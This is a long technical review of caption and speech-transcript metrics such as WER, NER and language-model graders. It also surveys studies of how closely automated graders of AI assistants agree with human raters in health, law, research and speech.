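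| Metric | Standard deviation, broadcast | Standard deviation, ASR | ASR correlation | ASR correlation, adjusted | Broadcast correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 18.0 | 12.7 | −0.39 | −0.51 | −0.69 |
| ACE2 | 0.28 | 0.21 | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.63 |
| NER | 3.15 | 3.69 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

For WER, u is 18.0 / 12.7 = 1.42, and the adjustment closes 42% of the gap between the correlations. If the true correlations were equal, chance would produce a gap as large as the remaining one about 18% of the time, compared with about 1% for the original gap. The adjustment therefore weakens the evidence that WER predicts ratings less well for ASR captions than for broadcast captions.

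NER scores, by contrast, varied more for ASR captions than for broadcast captions. Range restriction therefore cannot explain NER's weaker correlation for ASR captions, and adjusting for the difference in spread slightly widens the gap. By the same rough calculation, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time, so the evidence that the metric works less well on ASR captions is stronger for NER than for WER.

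Nobody selected the ASR captions from a wider pool, however, so there is no obvious full range to adjust them to. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* raises a similar problem about studies of employees, where the right reference group is all the applicants for a job, not only those hired. Here, the broadcast captions are only a convenient reference group. If a regulator were comparing ASR captions that vary as little as these did, the unadjusted −0.39 would describe how well word error rate performs. Correcting for noise is easier to justify, because the regulator wants to know what viewers in general think, not what 17 of them happened to say.

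Three of the 70 clips, with WERs of 54.5%, 59.6% and 71.2%, also account for more than half of the variance in the ASR captions' WER. Without them, there would have been an even narrower range of WERs to compare with the human ratings.

Noise and range restriction often occur together, since ratings become less reliable when the items are similar. In Cumlin's example from speech quality, a model's correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.87 on a whole dataset, but 0.62 on clean recordings and 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion. The ceiling that rating noise puts on the correlation also fell, from 0.95 to 0.82 and 0.70. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.92, 0.76 and 0.56, so noise explains only part of the decline.

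Something similar may have happened with the ASR captions. But if the ceiling for the broadcast ratings was 0.85, noise alone could explain WER's weaker result only if the ceiling for the ASR ratings was as low as 0.48. Thompson and colleagues have released the individual ratings, so other researchers can calculate both ceilings.

### What viewers can detect

A noise ceiling measures how well viewers agree with one another, not whether they noticed the errors. If everyone overlooks the same wrong word, their ratings can agree closely and produce a high ceiling, but a metric that counts the word still won't match those ratings.

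Arroyo Chavez and colleagues point out that caption readers have no independent record of what the speaker said. They have to judge the text from its context, the picture and any speech they can hear or lip-read. They can miss a wrong word if it is believable, and they may see no sign that a sentence is missing.

Viewers may also see errors where there are none. In the silent pilot, some reported errors even in the professional offline captions, which they could not check against the sound.

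Suppose half the variation in WER comes from errors viewers can detect and half from errors they can't, and the two are unrelated. Even if ratings depended only on the detectable errors and contained no noise, their correlation with WER would be −√0.5, or about −0.71. Adding more viewers would not strengthen the correlation. The effect is probably smaller in real clips, because captions with many undetectable errors tend to have many detectable ones too.

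The studies gave viewers very different ways to spot errors. The 2017 participants had the correct text on the screen, while the pilot participants had neither text nor sound. In the 2024 main study the sound was on, but 20 of the 54 DHH participants said they rarely or never watch videos with sound. The 2026 participants could choose whether to use sound, and 43% said they do not use audio with captions. The published correlations therefore combine ratings from people who could compare the captions with the speech and people who could not. With about eight ratings per clip in 2024, some clips will also have had more viewers who could hear the speech than others by chance, which adds to the random variation in the ratings.

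A weak correlation does not always mean that the metric is flawed. If a captioner leaves out a sentence, deaf viewers may rate the captions highly because they cannot tell that anything is missing, while WER correctly counts the omission as an error. The viewers' ratings are still the right standard for perceived quality, but they are an incomplete measure of equal access to what was said.

### Why more raters cannot remove a bias

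Noise pushes some ratings up and others down, so averaging over more viewers reduces it, whereas bias pushes every score from one source in the same direction. *Measured or Real?* (2026) makes the same distinction for measurements derived from machine-learning models. The correction for attenuation assumes that errors average to zero for every item, and the paper gives an example of shared error that no reliability correction can undo.

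The 2026 results allow a rough check of whether the lower WER of ASR captions reflects a bias of this kind. Their WER was 16.6 points lower than that of the broadcast captions. In the 2024 study, the average rating fell by about 0.03 to 0.04 for each additional point of WER. Noise in the ratings does not distort this slope on average, nor does a narrow range of WER if the relationship is linear. If the same slope held in 2026, viewers should have rated the ASR captions 0.5 to 0.6 points higher.

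Viewers rated them 0.10 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.20. The whole interval is well below the predicted difference. Testing ten times as many viewers would narrow the interval but would not change the 16.6-point gap in WER.

A metric can also correlate strongly with ratings within each source and still be biased between sources. Subtracting 10 points from the WER of every ASR clip would leave the ASR correlation at exactly −0.39, because the order and spacing of the clips would not change. But it would make ASR captions look even better relative to broadcast captions. A study that tests a metric on only one kind of caption cannot detect this bias, however many clips and viewers it has.

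## Do language models judge transcripts more as people do?

Language models' judgments of transcripts match people's more often than WER does, but the difference is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Counting wrong letters instead of wrong words narrows the gap, and so does better text clean-up. Almost all the evidence comes from people who read short transcripts next to the correct text, not from viewers of captioned video.

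### Earlier doubts about WER

Speech researchers questioned WER long before anyone tested it on television captions. In *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003) compared two versions of a recogniser for flight enquiries, one using general statistics about which words follow each other and the other using a model designed to pick out details such as the departure city. The second version had a higher WER (12.0% against 8.2%) but a lower error rate for the details (9.8% against 11.6%). It turned "a flight that flies from Memphis" into "a flight the flights from Memphis", which did not affect the details, while the general version turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", losing the airline's name. With a more accurate recogniser, the two versions were almost equal on details (8.8% and 9.0%), so WER was most misleading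 when recognition was poor.

Mishra, Ljolje and Gilbert's *Predicting human perceived accuracy of ASR systems* (2011) compared WER with people's judgements of voicemail transcripts. The correlation was 0.65, about as strong as WER's correlation with ratings of synchronised broadcast captions in 2026. A metric that gave different errors different weights reached 0.91.

*Automatic Human Utility Evaluation of ASR Systems* (Favre, Cheung and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 98 people played a newly hired manager with 25 minutes to find the decisions in a recorded meeting. They worked from a clickable summary made of transcript excerpts. The ASR versions had average WERs between 27% and 49%. WER had almost no correlation (0.017) with participants' scores. However, participants could also play the recording, so they could work around a bad transcript, and even correct transcripts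 did not always lead to better scores. Favre and colleagues also object to asking people how accurate a transcript is, because people normally read transcripts to get something done.

### Comparing meanings with embeddings

ACE uses word2vec, a simple kind of embedding that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Newer language models calculate a word's numbers from the whole sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

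In Kim, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Distance*, the proposed metric, SemDist, turns the reference and the transcript into one list each and compares the two. It is based on the cosine similarity of the lists a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, and the distance is one minus the similarity. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. BERTScore, a related metric, gives each word or word fragment its own embedding, pairs it with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities.

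To test such metrics, Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues (2026), in *HATS*, collected preferences from 143 French speakers. Each person saw 50 correct sentences from radio and television and, for each one, chose the better of two faulty transcripts from different recognisers. Each of the 1,000 pairs of transcripts received at least seven votes, and the vote was unanimous for 371 pairs.

The researchers deliberately picked difficult pairs, including many with equal WERs. They counted a tie as a failure of the metric, because people had been able to choose. That is reasonable if the metric must pick a winner, but it makes WER look worse than a coin toss on the pairs where it has no preference. The columns with ties split evenly are a calculation from the published figures:

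| Metric | Unanimous pairs | Unanimous, ties split | All pairs | All, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 75% | 49% | 63% |
| Character error rate | 77% | 86% | 60% | 71% |
| Phoneme error rate | 80% | 87% | 64% | 73% |
| BERTScore (multilingual model) | 84% | 84% | 70% | 71% |
| SemDist (best model) | 90% | 90% | 73% | 73% |

Character error rate (CER) applies the WER formula to letters, and phoneme error rate applies it to speech sounds. With ties split, WER is still the worst of the five metrics, but SemDist's lead over CER and phoneme error rate nearly disappears on the full set. SemDist's results also depend on the language model it uses. With one French model, it agreed with the unanimous votes only 65% of the time.

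One of the French pairs shows why letters work better than words. The speaker said "encore du rock" ("still rock"). One transcript has "corps du rock" ("body of rock") and the other has "encore du rok". Both have one wrong word out of three, so WER is 33% for each. CER is 29% for the first and 7% for the second, because "rok" is only one letter short. But CER doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning. In the library caption used earlier, "now" for "not" changes a single letter, so it would raise CER less than the missing "the".

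In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in English with 119 people and 1,000 pairs of audiobook transcripts. On the pairs with unanimous votes, WER matched the vote 75.5% of the time and CER 86.3%. These are almost the same as the French figures with ties split. The French researchers had suggested that CER might do well because French has many silent letters, but the English result makes that less likely.

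Sharma and colleagues tried many versions of SemDist and BERTScore, with different language models and ways of combining their numbers. The best version of SemDist clearly beat WER. Its lead over CER could have been chance, even though picking the best of many versions on the same data tends to inflate the winner's score. No version of BERTScore beat CER. The researchers recommend reporting CER by default, with a semantic metric as a second check.

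Embedding scores are also hard to interpret, because a similarity of 0.75 does not correspond to any particular number of wrong words. Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026), in *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, tried to turn SemDist into a count of the fewest words someone would have to correct to bring the distance below a threshold. On 900 of the French pairs, the count matched unanimous votes 67.9% of the time, well below plain SemDist's 88.8% and close to WER's 62.5%. They conclude that people pay more attention to how serious the errors are than to how many there are.

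### How a language model grades a transcript

The simplest method is to have a language model choose between two transcripts, as the French volunteers did. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave the model one solved example, followed by a reference and two transcripts. The model had to explain its reasoning and finish with the letter of the better transcript. In the solved example, the correct choice was a transcript with an extra "uh", because the other had a worse grammatical error.

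OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with 94% of the unanimous votes and 79% of all majority votes. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, reached 92% and 78%. The best SemDist reached 90% and 73%, so GPT-4.1 matched people's choices on about 15 more of the 371 unanimous pairs and about 60 more of all 1,000. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, did no better than chance. The researchers also had models label single transcripts as identical, useful, bad or incomprehensible, but compared these labels only with SemDist scores, so it is unknown whether people would have chosen the same labels.

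A choice between two transcripts doesn't explain what is wrong with either of them. Parulekar and Jyothi (2025), in *LASER*, instead have the model grade every error. Their prompt takes it through these steps:

1. Split both texts into words and line them up.
2. List the mismatches and assign each one to a type, using the examples in the prompt.
3. Deduct nothing for harmless variants such as "10" for "ten", 0.5 for small slips in spelling or grammar, and 1 for wrong words, significant omissions or additions, and other changes of meaning.
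4. Add up the deductions, divide by the number of words in the reference and subtract the result from 1.

The method suits Hindi, which has several accepted spellings for many English loan words. In one request to a bank, the recogniser spelled the bank's name differently from the reference. The WER was 42%, but both LASER and the human graders gave the transcript a perfect score of 1.

For the library caption, a grader might deduct 1 for "now", 1 for the added "early" and 0.5 for the missing "the". The score is then 1 − 2.5/10 = 0.75, close to the 0.70 that corresponds to a WER of 30%. The maximum deduction per error is 1, so LASER can reduce the penalty for harmless errors but can't penalize a reversed meaning more than any other wrong word.

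LASER scores produced with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.94 with human scores on 172 Hindi sentences. The human scorers had received the same instructions, examples and list of error types as the model, so the correlation shows that the model can apply these rules much as people do, but not that the rules match what readers care about. Scores can also vary slightly when the same model grades the same sentence again.

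#### Grading one error in context

*SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether each error matters in context. Its software first groups the differences between transcript and reference into short segments, so that a word split in two stays together. For each segment, a language model answers structured questions about how the meaning has changed and whether a reader could recover it from the context. That context includes ten utterances before and after. Fixed rules convert the answers into a verdict of "consequential" or "inconsequential". The final score is the number of word errors in consequential segments divided by the length of the reference.

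One of their examples resembles the library caption. The speaker says "you have not changed the story". One recogniser drops "not", and another keeps it but adds "uh" and "well". The first transcript has the lower WER, at 8.3% against 16.7%, but the new score is 8.3% for the first and 0% for the second.

Five people labelled 600 segments, and the majority decided each label. Gu and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged segments that people also considered consequential) and recall (the share of consequential segments that the grader flagged):

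F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same language model scored 0.745 when asked directly for a verdict, 0.822 with the structured questions, and 0.843 when it also had the surrounding text. Most of the gain came from the questions. With three other language models, the full method scored between 0.774 and 0.795, so the result depends partly on the model.

### How much does text clean-up explain?

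A language model can ignore formatting differences that WER counts as errors, so some of its advantage may come from normalisation rather than a grasp of meaning. *MU-Bench* (Li and Ray, 2026) tested both together on 4,270 recordings of callers to an AI banking agent in English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin.

Their grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compares a transcript with the reference and classifies the transcript as having a significant error, a minor error or none. A significant error seriously distorts the meaning or misspells any part of a name, email address, code or similar detail. The metric, utterance error rate, is the share of utterances with a significant error, averaged over the five languages.

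To check the grader, native speakers, one per language, graded a total of 1,847 transcripts using the same three categories. The table gives Cohen's kappa for agreement on whether a transcript had a significant error. In the first WER column, any difference from the reference counts as a significant error. In the second, a transcript counts as having one only if its WER exceeds the threshold that best matched the human grades.

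| Text clean-up | WER, any difference | WER, best threshold | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Whisper's rules | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Language model with access to the reference | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Clean-up alone raised WER's kappa from 0.10 to 0.53, and a suitable threshold raised it to 0.67. The grader's kappa was 0.78, so its remaining lead is 0.11. Formatting accounted for most of the original gap between 0.78 and 0.10. Choosing the threshold with hindsight helped only slightly, since kappa was still 0.65 when Li and Ray chose it on four languages and tested it on the fifth.

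This result only partly supports simple counting, because the best clean-up also used a language model. The model saw the reference and rewrote the transcript in the same format, for example deciding whether "52" stood for "five two" or "fifty-two". It also hid 12 of the 263 significant errors by rewriting them to match the reference. With Whisper's fixed rules, WER reached only 0.40 at best. The grader gained almost nothing from the clean-up, so a developer who can afford the grader may not need the clean-up.

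Fixed rules can still be improved. Kuhn and Zimmermann scored the same transcripts in 52 languages with three tools. The average WER was 43.4% with JiWER, 39.6% with Whisper's normaliser and 35.7% with their own, which also matches compound words whether or not they are written with a space. They did not test whether the lower figures match people's judgements more closely.

The grader missed about 24% of the transcripts that people considered significantly wrong. A smaller model that Li and Ray tried in its place missed 42%, and its kappa was 0.68, down from 0.78 and about the same as WER with the best clean-up and threshold. Only one person graded each language, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed, or how close 0.78 comes to that level.

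Li and Ray also ran LASER's prompt on the same transcripts. Its kappa was 0.56, only slightly higher than the 0.53 for WER with the same clean-up and no threshold. One reason is that LASER deducts points for filler words such as "um", which these raters ignored. A grader's agreement with people can therefore drop sharply when the people follow different rules.

### Small test sets chosen by the grader

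*Interactive ASR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether a transcript keeps the meaning of the reference. To validate the model, 23 ordinary annotators and 5 experts judged 120 transcripts. The model's judgements correlated at 0.83 with the average human judgement, slightly above the experts' 0.81, though, as with caption ratings, matching a single person is a modest achievement.

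The choice of transcripts is a bigger problem. The researchers selected them so that the model had initially passed half and failed half. In ordinary use, it failed only 14% of the initial transcripts from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and online videos.

Suppose, for example, that people agree with 90% of the model's passes and 90% of its fails. In the balanced set, the model's verdicts correlate with people's at 0.80, and the model catches 90% of the transcripts that people reject. If the model fails only 14% of transcripts, the correlation drops to 0.68 and the model catches only 60% of those that people reject. This is because it now passes many more transcripts, and people still reject 10% of the ones it passes.

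Gu and colleagues later tried this grading method on their 600 segments. It caught 95.5% of the consequential errors, but people considered only 30% of the errors it flagged to be consequential. This was not a direct replication, because they used another language model and short segments instead of whole utterances. Still, it shows that a correlation of 0.83 on 120 selected transcripts is weak evidence of how the method will perform elsewhere.

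A follow-up paper, *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), made the verdicts more stable. The model compares each pair of texts in both orders in each of three rounds, and a transcript passes only if the model judges the meaning to be the same in both orders in at least two rounds. Using three rounds instead of one raised the correlation with people's judgments from 0.854 to 0.863, again on 120 examples. Five or seven rounds did no better overall.

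The recogniser and language model were the same as in the first study, but 21% of GigaSpeech transcripts failed at the start, up from 14%. The stricter rule for passing is a likely reason. Published error rates for the same recogniser may therefore differ because of the grading procedure.

### Could a language model do the NER scoring?

NER would benefit most from automation because scoring by hand takes so long. *Comparison and Adaptation of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Quality Assessment of Re-Speaking* (2016) explains why the scoring was hard to automate with older software. Respeakers paraphrase, and comparing the words alone cannot show whether a paraphrase is accurate.

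Language models can already do parts of NER grading. LASER sorts errors by severity, much as NER does, and SMART judges whether the reader can recover the meaning from the context. An automated NER grader would also have to divide speech into idea units, separate the captioner's edits from recognition errors, and check speaker labels, punctuation and descriptions of sounds. Some of these tasks would require the video, which neither LASER nor SMART uses. Neither study compared its grades with those of certified NER evaluators.

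Small mistakes in judging severity could change whether a clip passes. Suppose a 300-word clip has 16 standard errors, each with a deduction of 0.5 points. The deductions total 8 points and the score is 97.3, below the required 98. If the grader calls eight of the errors minor, at 0.25 points each, the total falls to 6 points and the clip passes with exactly 98. Minor errors may be particularly hard to recognise. When Parulekar and Jyothi trained a small model to grade pairs of words, it identified 25 of 28 major errors but only 6 of 9 minor ones.

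Even perfect automation of NER scoring would only reproduce what trained evaluators do now. NER scores from Thompson and colleagues' evaluators predicted viewers' ratings no better than WER did. Reliable automation would save a great deal of work and let regulators check many more programmes, but it would not bring the scores closer to viewers' opinions.

### Meaning is only part of caption quality

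The raters in these studies of language-model grading had a much easier task than caption viewers. They could see what the speaker had said, read at their own pace and concentrate on the text. Delay, speaker changes and caption position did not affect their answers.

The grading rules also reflect particular uses of a transcript. In Li and Ray's data, utterances in which callers gave details such as names and codes had a lower WER than the others (15.0% against 18.7%) but a much higher share of significant errors (28.6% against 17.0%). One wrong letter in an email address can make it useless to a bank, while a viewer may hardly care about the same mistake in a talk show guest's name.

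The percentages from the preference studies also cannot be compared with the correlations from the caption studies. The two versions of a sentence in a preference study have the same topic, speaker and type of programme. All three can differ when a regulator compares a news bulletin with a football match, so a grader that usually picks the better version of a sentence may still rank the two programmes incorrectly.

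The transcripts in all these grading studies came from speech recognisers, so the results do not show whether a language model would grade human captions fairly. It might not count captioners' harmless paraphrases as errors, which would reduce WER's bias in favour of ASR. But it might also penalise the sentences they leave out, as LASER's rules would, and so keep part of that bias. Researchers could test this directly with Thompson and colleagues' clips and ratings.

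## How often do automated graders of AI assistants agree with people?

In several recent studies, an automated grader agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. This was true of legal and financial answers graded against explicit criteria. On health advice, graders agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed among themselves, and on tone of voice and background sounds in spoken replies, they hardly agreed with people at all. Even when a grader matches human agreement, that agreement can be low. Two experts comparing the same research reports chose the same one only 58% of the time.

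### Three ways to grade an answer

Suppose a user writes that their father has chest pain and is sweating, and asks what to do. The assistant tells them to call an ambulance at once and not drive to the hospital, but doesn't explain what to do until the ambulance arrives.

An automated grader can score a single answer by reading it with the question, writing a short explanation and giving a rating, such as 7 out of 10. This method takes little work because each answer needs only one rating. But it can miss small differences between answers, and another grader might give the same answer an 8.

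In a pairwise choice, the grader also sees another assistant's answer and picks the better one or declares a tie. If the other answer explains what to do while waiting, the first will probably lose. Graders sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers often run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of assistants, since 18 assistants form 153 pairs for every question.

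The third design is a rubric, a list of criteria written for this particular question. Each criterion carries points, and the grader decides separately whether the answer meets it:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | Yes |
| Advises against driving to the hospital | +5 | Yes |
| Explains what to do while waiting | +5 | No |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | No |

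The score is the total points for the criteria met divided by the highest possible total, so here it is 15 / 20 = 0.75. If the answer had also suggested waiting, the score would be 7 / 20 = 0.35. HealthBench, a 2025 collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, uses this formula (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*).

Rubrics should make agreement easier because they replace one vague question with several specific ones. But two people can agree that an answer meets a criterion without agreeing that the criterion is good. A grader can also apply every criterion correctly and still produce a meaningless score if the criteria conflict. When Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan, they found contradictions in the original rubrics. One rubric, for a conversation about a woman taking an antidepressant, gave 7 points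 for suggesting that she split or skip doses but deducted 10 for recommending such changes without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first.

### MT-Bench and the treatment of ties

The best-known comparison of graders with people is Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six assistants answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, giving about 3,000 votes. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the same pairs:

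| Comparison | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First answers, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up answers, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Follow-up answers, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The often-quoted 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people leaves out every comparison that either of them judged a tie. Zheng and colleagues also counted a comparison as a tie if GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was reversed. For the first answers, excluding ties removed 36% of the comparisons, presumably the hardest ones. GPT-4's agreement with people is 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement when ties are excluded, but only 49% of the way when they are included.

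Excluding ties can also hide the difference between a good grader and a poor one. Zheng and colleagues tested three graders on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous assistants the same question and vote for the better answer. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with 87% of the votes, and the weaker GPT-3.5 with 83%. With ties included, the figures were 64% and 54%. GPT-3.5 gave fewer clear verdicts, so the calculation without ties left out more of its failures.

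Agreement also rose with the gap between the assistants' win rates, from about 70% when the rates were similar to nearly 100% when they were far apart. The six assistants in the MT-Bench test ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a model with no training as an assistant, so many choices must have been easy. The 85% agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well a grader would separate two of today's leading assistants.

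When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of these disagreements may have come from human mistakes or differences in taste, but a fluent explanation can persuade even people who were right the first time.

### Recent graders and individual people

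Researchers can test whether a grader could replace a human rater by comparing its agreement with one person to that person's agreement with another person. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 make this comparison possible.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with criteria written by professionals in those fields. Two experts and three graders judged answers to 101 of the tasks. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each checked 30 assistant replies for a particular kind of undesirable behaviour. Hisada and colleagues ran graders on 52 of the original HealthBench conversations, which had 852 physician verdicts.

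The other two studies concern scientific work by AI. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled attempts to discover scientific laws, judging whether each was valid, how accurate its structure was and whether the model had merely memorised the law. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-generated research reports, with five experts per pair.

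| Task | Measure | Grader and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and finance (Akyürek and colleagues) | κ | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Undesirable behaviour (*EUDAIMONIA*) | κ | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Health advice (Hisada and colleagues) | Balanced F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Scientific laws (*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*) | κ | 0.66 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| Research reports (*The Alien Space of Science*) | Same choice | 68% | 58% |

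Balanced F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the criteria an answer meets and one for those it doesn't.

None of the gaps is large, and several could easily be due to chance. The 68% for research reports has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. In law and finance, two of the three graders had a slightly higher κ than the experts, but all three had a lower F1 (0.77 to 0.80, against 0.81). The table's clearest case of graders falling short is in health, where the gap is only about 0.06.

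These checks may also somewhat overstate how often graders agree with people. Most come from papers that rely on the grader for their main results, and researchers who found poor agreement would probably improve the instructions or choose another model before publishing.

### When the human standard is a consensus

Many studies compare the grader with a consensus of several people. This can make a grader seem better than human raters when it is only as good as they are.

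Hisada and colleagues had two physicians per conversation judge whether an answer met each criterion in their Japanese test. A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements. Nine automated graders had a balanced F1 of 0.795 to 0.851 against the 997 final verdicts. The two physicians had 0.756 against each other, so all nine graders appear to outperform them.

But the physicians had a harder test. A mistake by either of them lowers their agreement, whereas many of those mistakes were corrected in the final verdicts. Suppose two physicians each give the right verdict 86% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right or both be wrong, and therefore agree, 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76% of the time. The real physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items.

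The two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final verdicts, slightly above the best grader's 0.851. This comparison favours the physicians, because their own judgements helped determine those verdicts. The best grader was therefore probably about as reliable as one physician.

That grader was Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol came last of the nine. On average, it scored conversations 0.22 points lower than the physicians did, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 1. Letting Qwen reason at length before answering made its grading slightly worse. A stronger model is not necessarily a better grader, so developers have to test the model they intend to use.

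*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a study of whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, offers a fairer comparison with a consensus. In it, 468 paid online workers assessed 900 replies, with about five assessments per reply. The study measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also works for numerical scores and for more than two raters. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the workers' average score clearly better (0.583) than a single worker agreed with the average of the others (0.320).

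The gap looks even larger in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), where 16 experts rated management advice. The grader's scores correlated at 0.715 with the experts' average, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. The right comparison is again with an additional expert, who would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of 16, by the formulas used earlier for caption ratings. The grader still does much better, but the sample is very small. The p-value for one of the rated qualities implies that the correlation came from about ten items.

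### Factual answers, mathematics and code

Automated grading is easier when the grader has the correct answer. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember long tasks, supplies a reference answer for each question. At least two people labelled 300 of the agents' answers as right or wrong, and the grader matched their verdict on 92.7%. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), people and a grader scored 100 answers to questions that require several steps of reasoning, and their scores for factual accuracy correlated at 0.88. Both results suggest that automated grading is fairly reliable on questions of this kind, though neither comes with a figure for agreement between people.

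A high percentage of agreement can be due largely to chance, especially when one verdict is rare. If two raters each call 95 of 100 answers correct and agree on 92 of them, κ is only 0.16. If they each call half the answers correct, the same 92% gives a κ of 0.84. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes this problem in a check on replies from recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. For two of the labels, the grader and the researchers nearly always agreed, but κ was low because one possible answer was rare. κ alone then makes the grader look worse than it is, though the percentage doesn't show whether the grader can recognise the rare cases.

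A constant difference between two sets of scores does not affect their correlation, so *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 graders in two steps. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of these passed the second test, which compared their kappas with those of human raters.

On difficult questions, a developer may not want a grader that agrees with people. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that people without specialist knowledge can't reliably check a complicated proof or program, and may prefer an answer because it is longer or sounds plausible. They therefore built 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, to questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so style gave little indication of which was correct.

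GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 57% of the pairs. A grader had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders, which random guessing would achieve in only 25% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing GPT-4o's result as little better than guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, reached 81% overall, with 100% on programming but only 68% on general knowledge. The models graded answers about as accurately as they answered the questions themselves. GPT-4o, for example, solved 55% of the problems.

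Some newer models have narrowed this gap more than others. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested whether they could find faulty steps in written reasoning. GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 83.9 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the steps Claude flagged were faulty, but it missed many others, so a developer who used it to check solutions would have accepted some bad ones.

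### Where graders and people disagree most

Agreement depends heavily on the quality being judged. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models the same instructions human raters had received for 20 collections of texts. GPT-4o's κ was 0.84 for judging which of two answers followed an instruction, but −0.24, worse than chance, for judging whether a conversation was safe. These agreement levels are out of date, but the study's human baselines help show which poor results were real failures.

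For one set of chatbot replies, GPT-4o's agreement with the combined human verdict was a κ of 0.05, compared with 0.58 for a single person, so the grader failed at a task people could do. On the safety conversations, a single person reached only 0.27, so even a good grader could not have scored highly. On a set of medical questions, many models gave explanations instead of verdicts, and the researchers replaced the missing verdicts with random ones. Agreement near zero there partly reflects missing verdicts rather than bad judgement.

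*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's ratings of personality traits in 300 replies with those from a group of automated graders. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.60 for how guarded a reply was, but at 0.14 for how deferential it was. The researchers deliberately chose replies with a wide range of scores, which normally raises a correlation, so the figure for deference is especially poor.

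Small models can be unreliable even for general ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small models that run on ordinary local hardware. Their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.28 and 0.34, but with each other at 0.53. Two graders can therefore agree because they make the same mistakes, so adding a second grader does not replace checking against human ratings.

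#### Spoken replies

In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared how automated graders and people judged conversations with voice assistants. They kept 1,602 pairwise choices and 1,599 rubric assessments from human listeners, covering ten assistants and a set of replies spoken by people. Some tasks depended on the words, others on tone of voice or background sounds.

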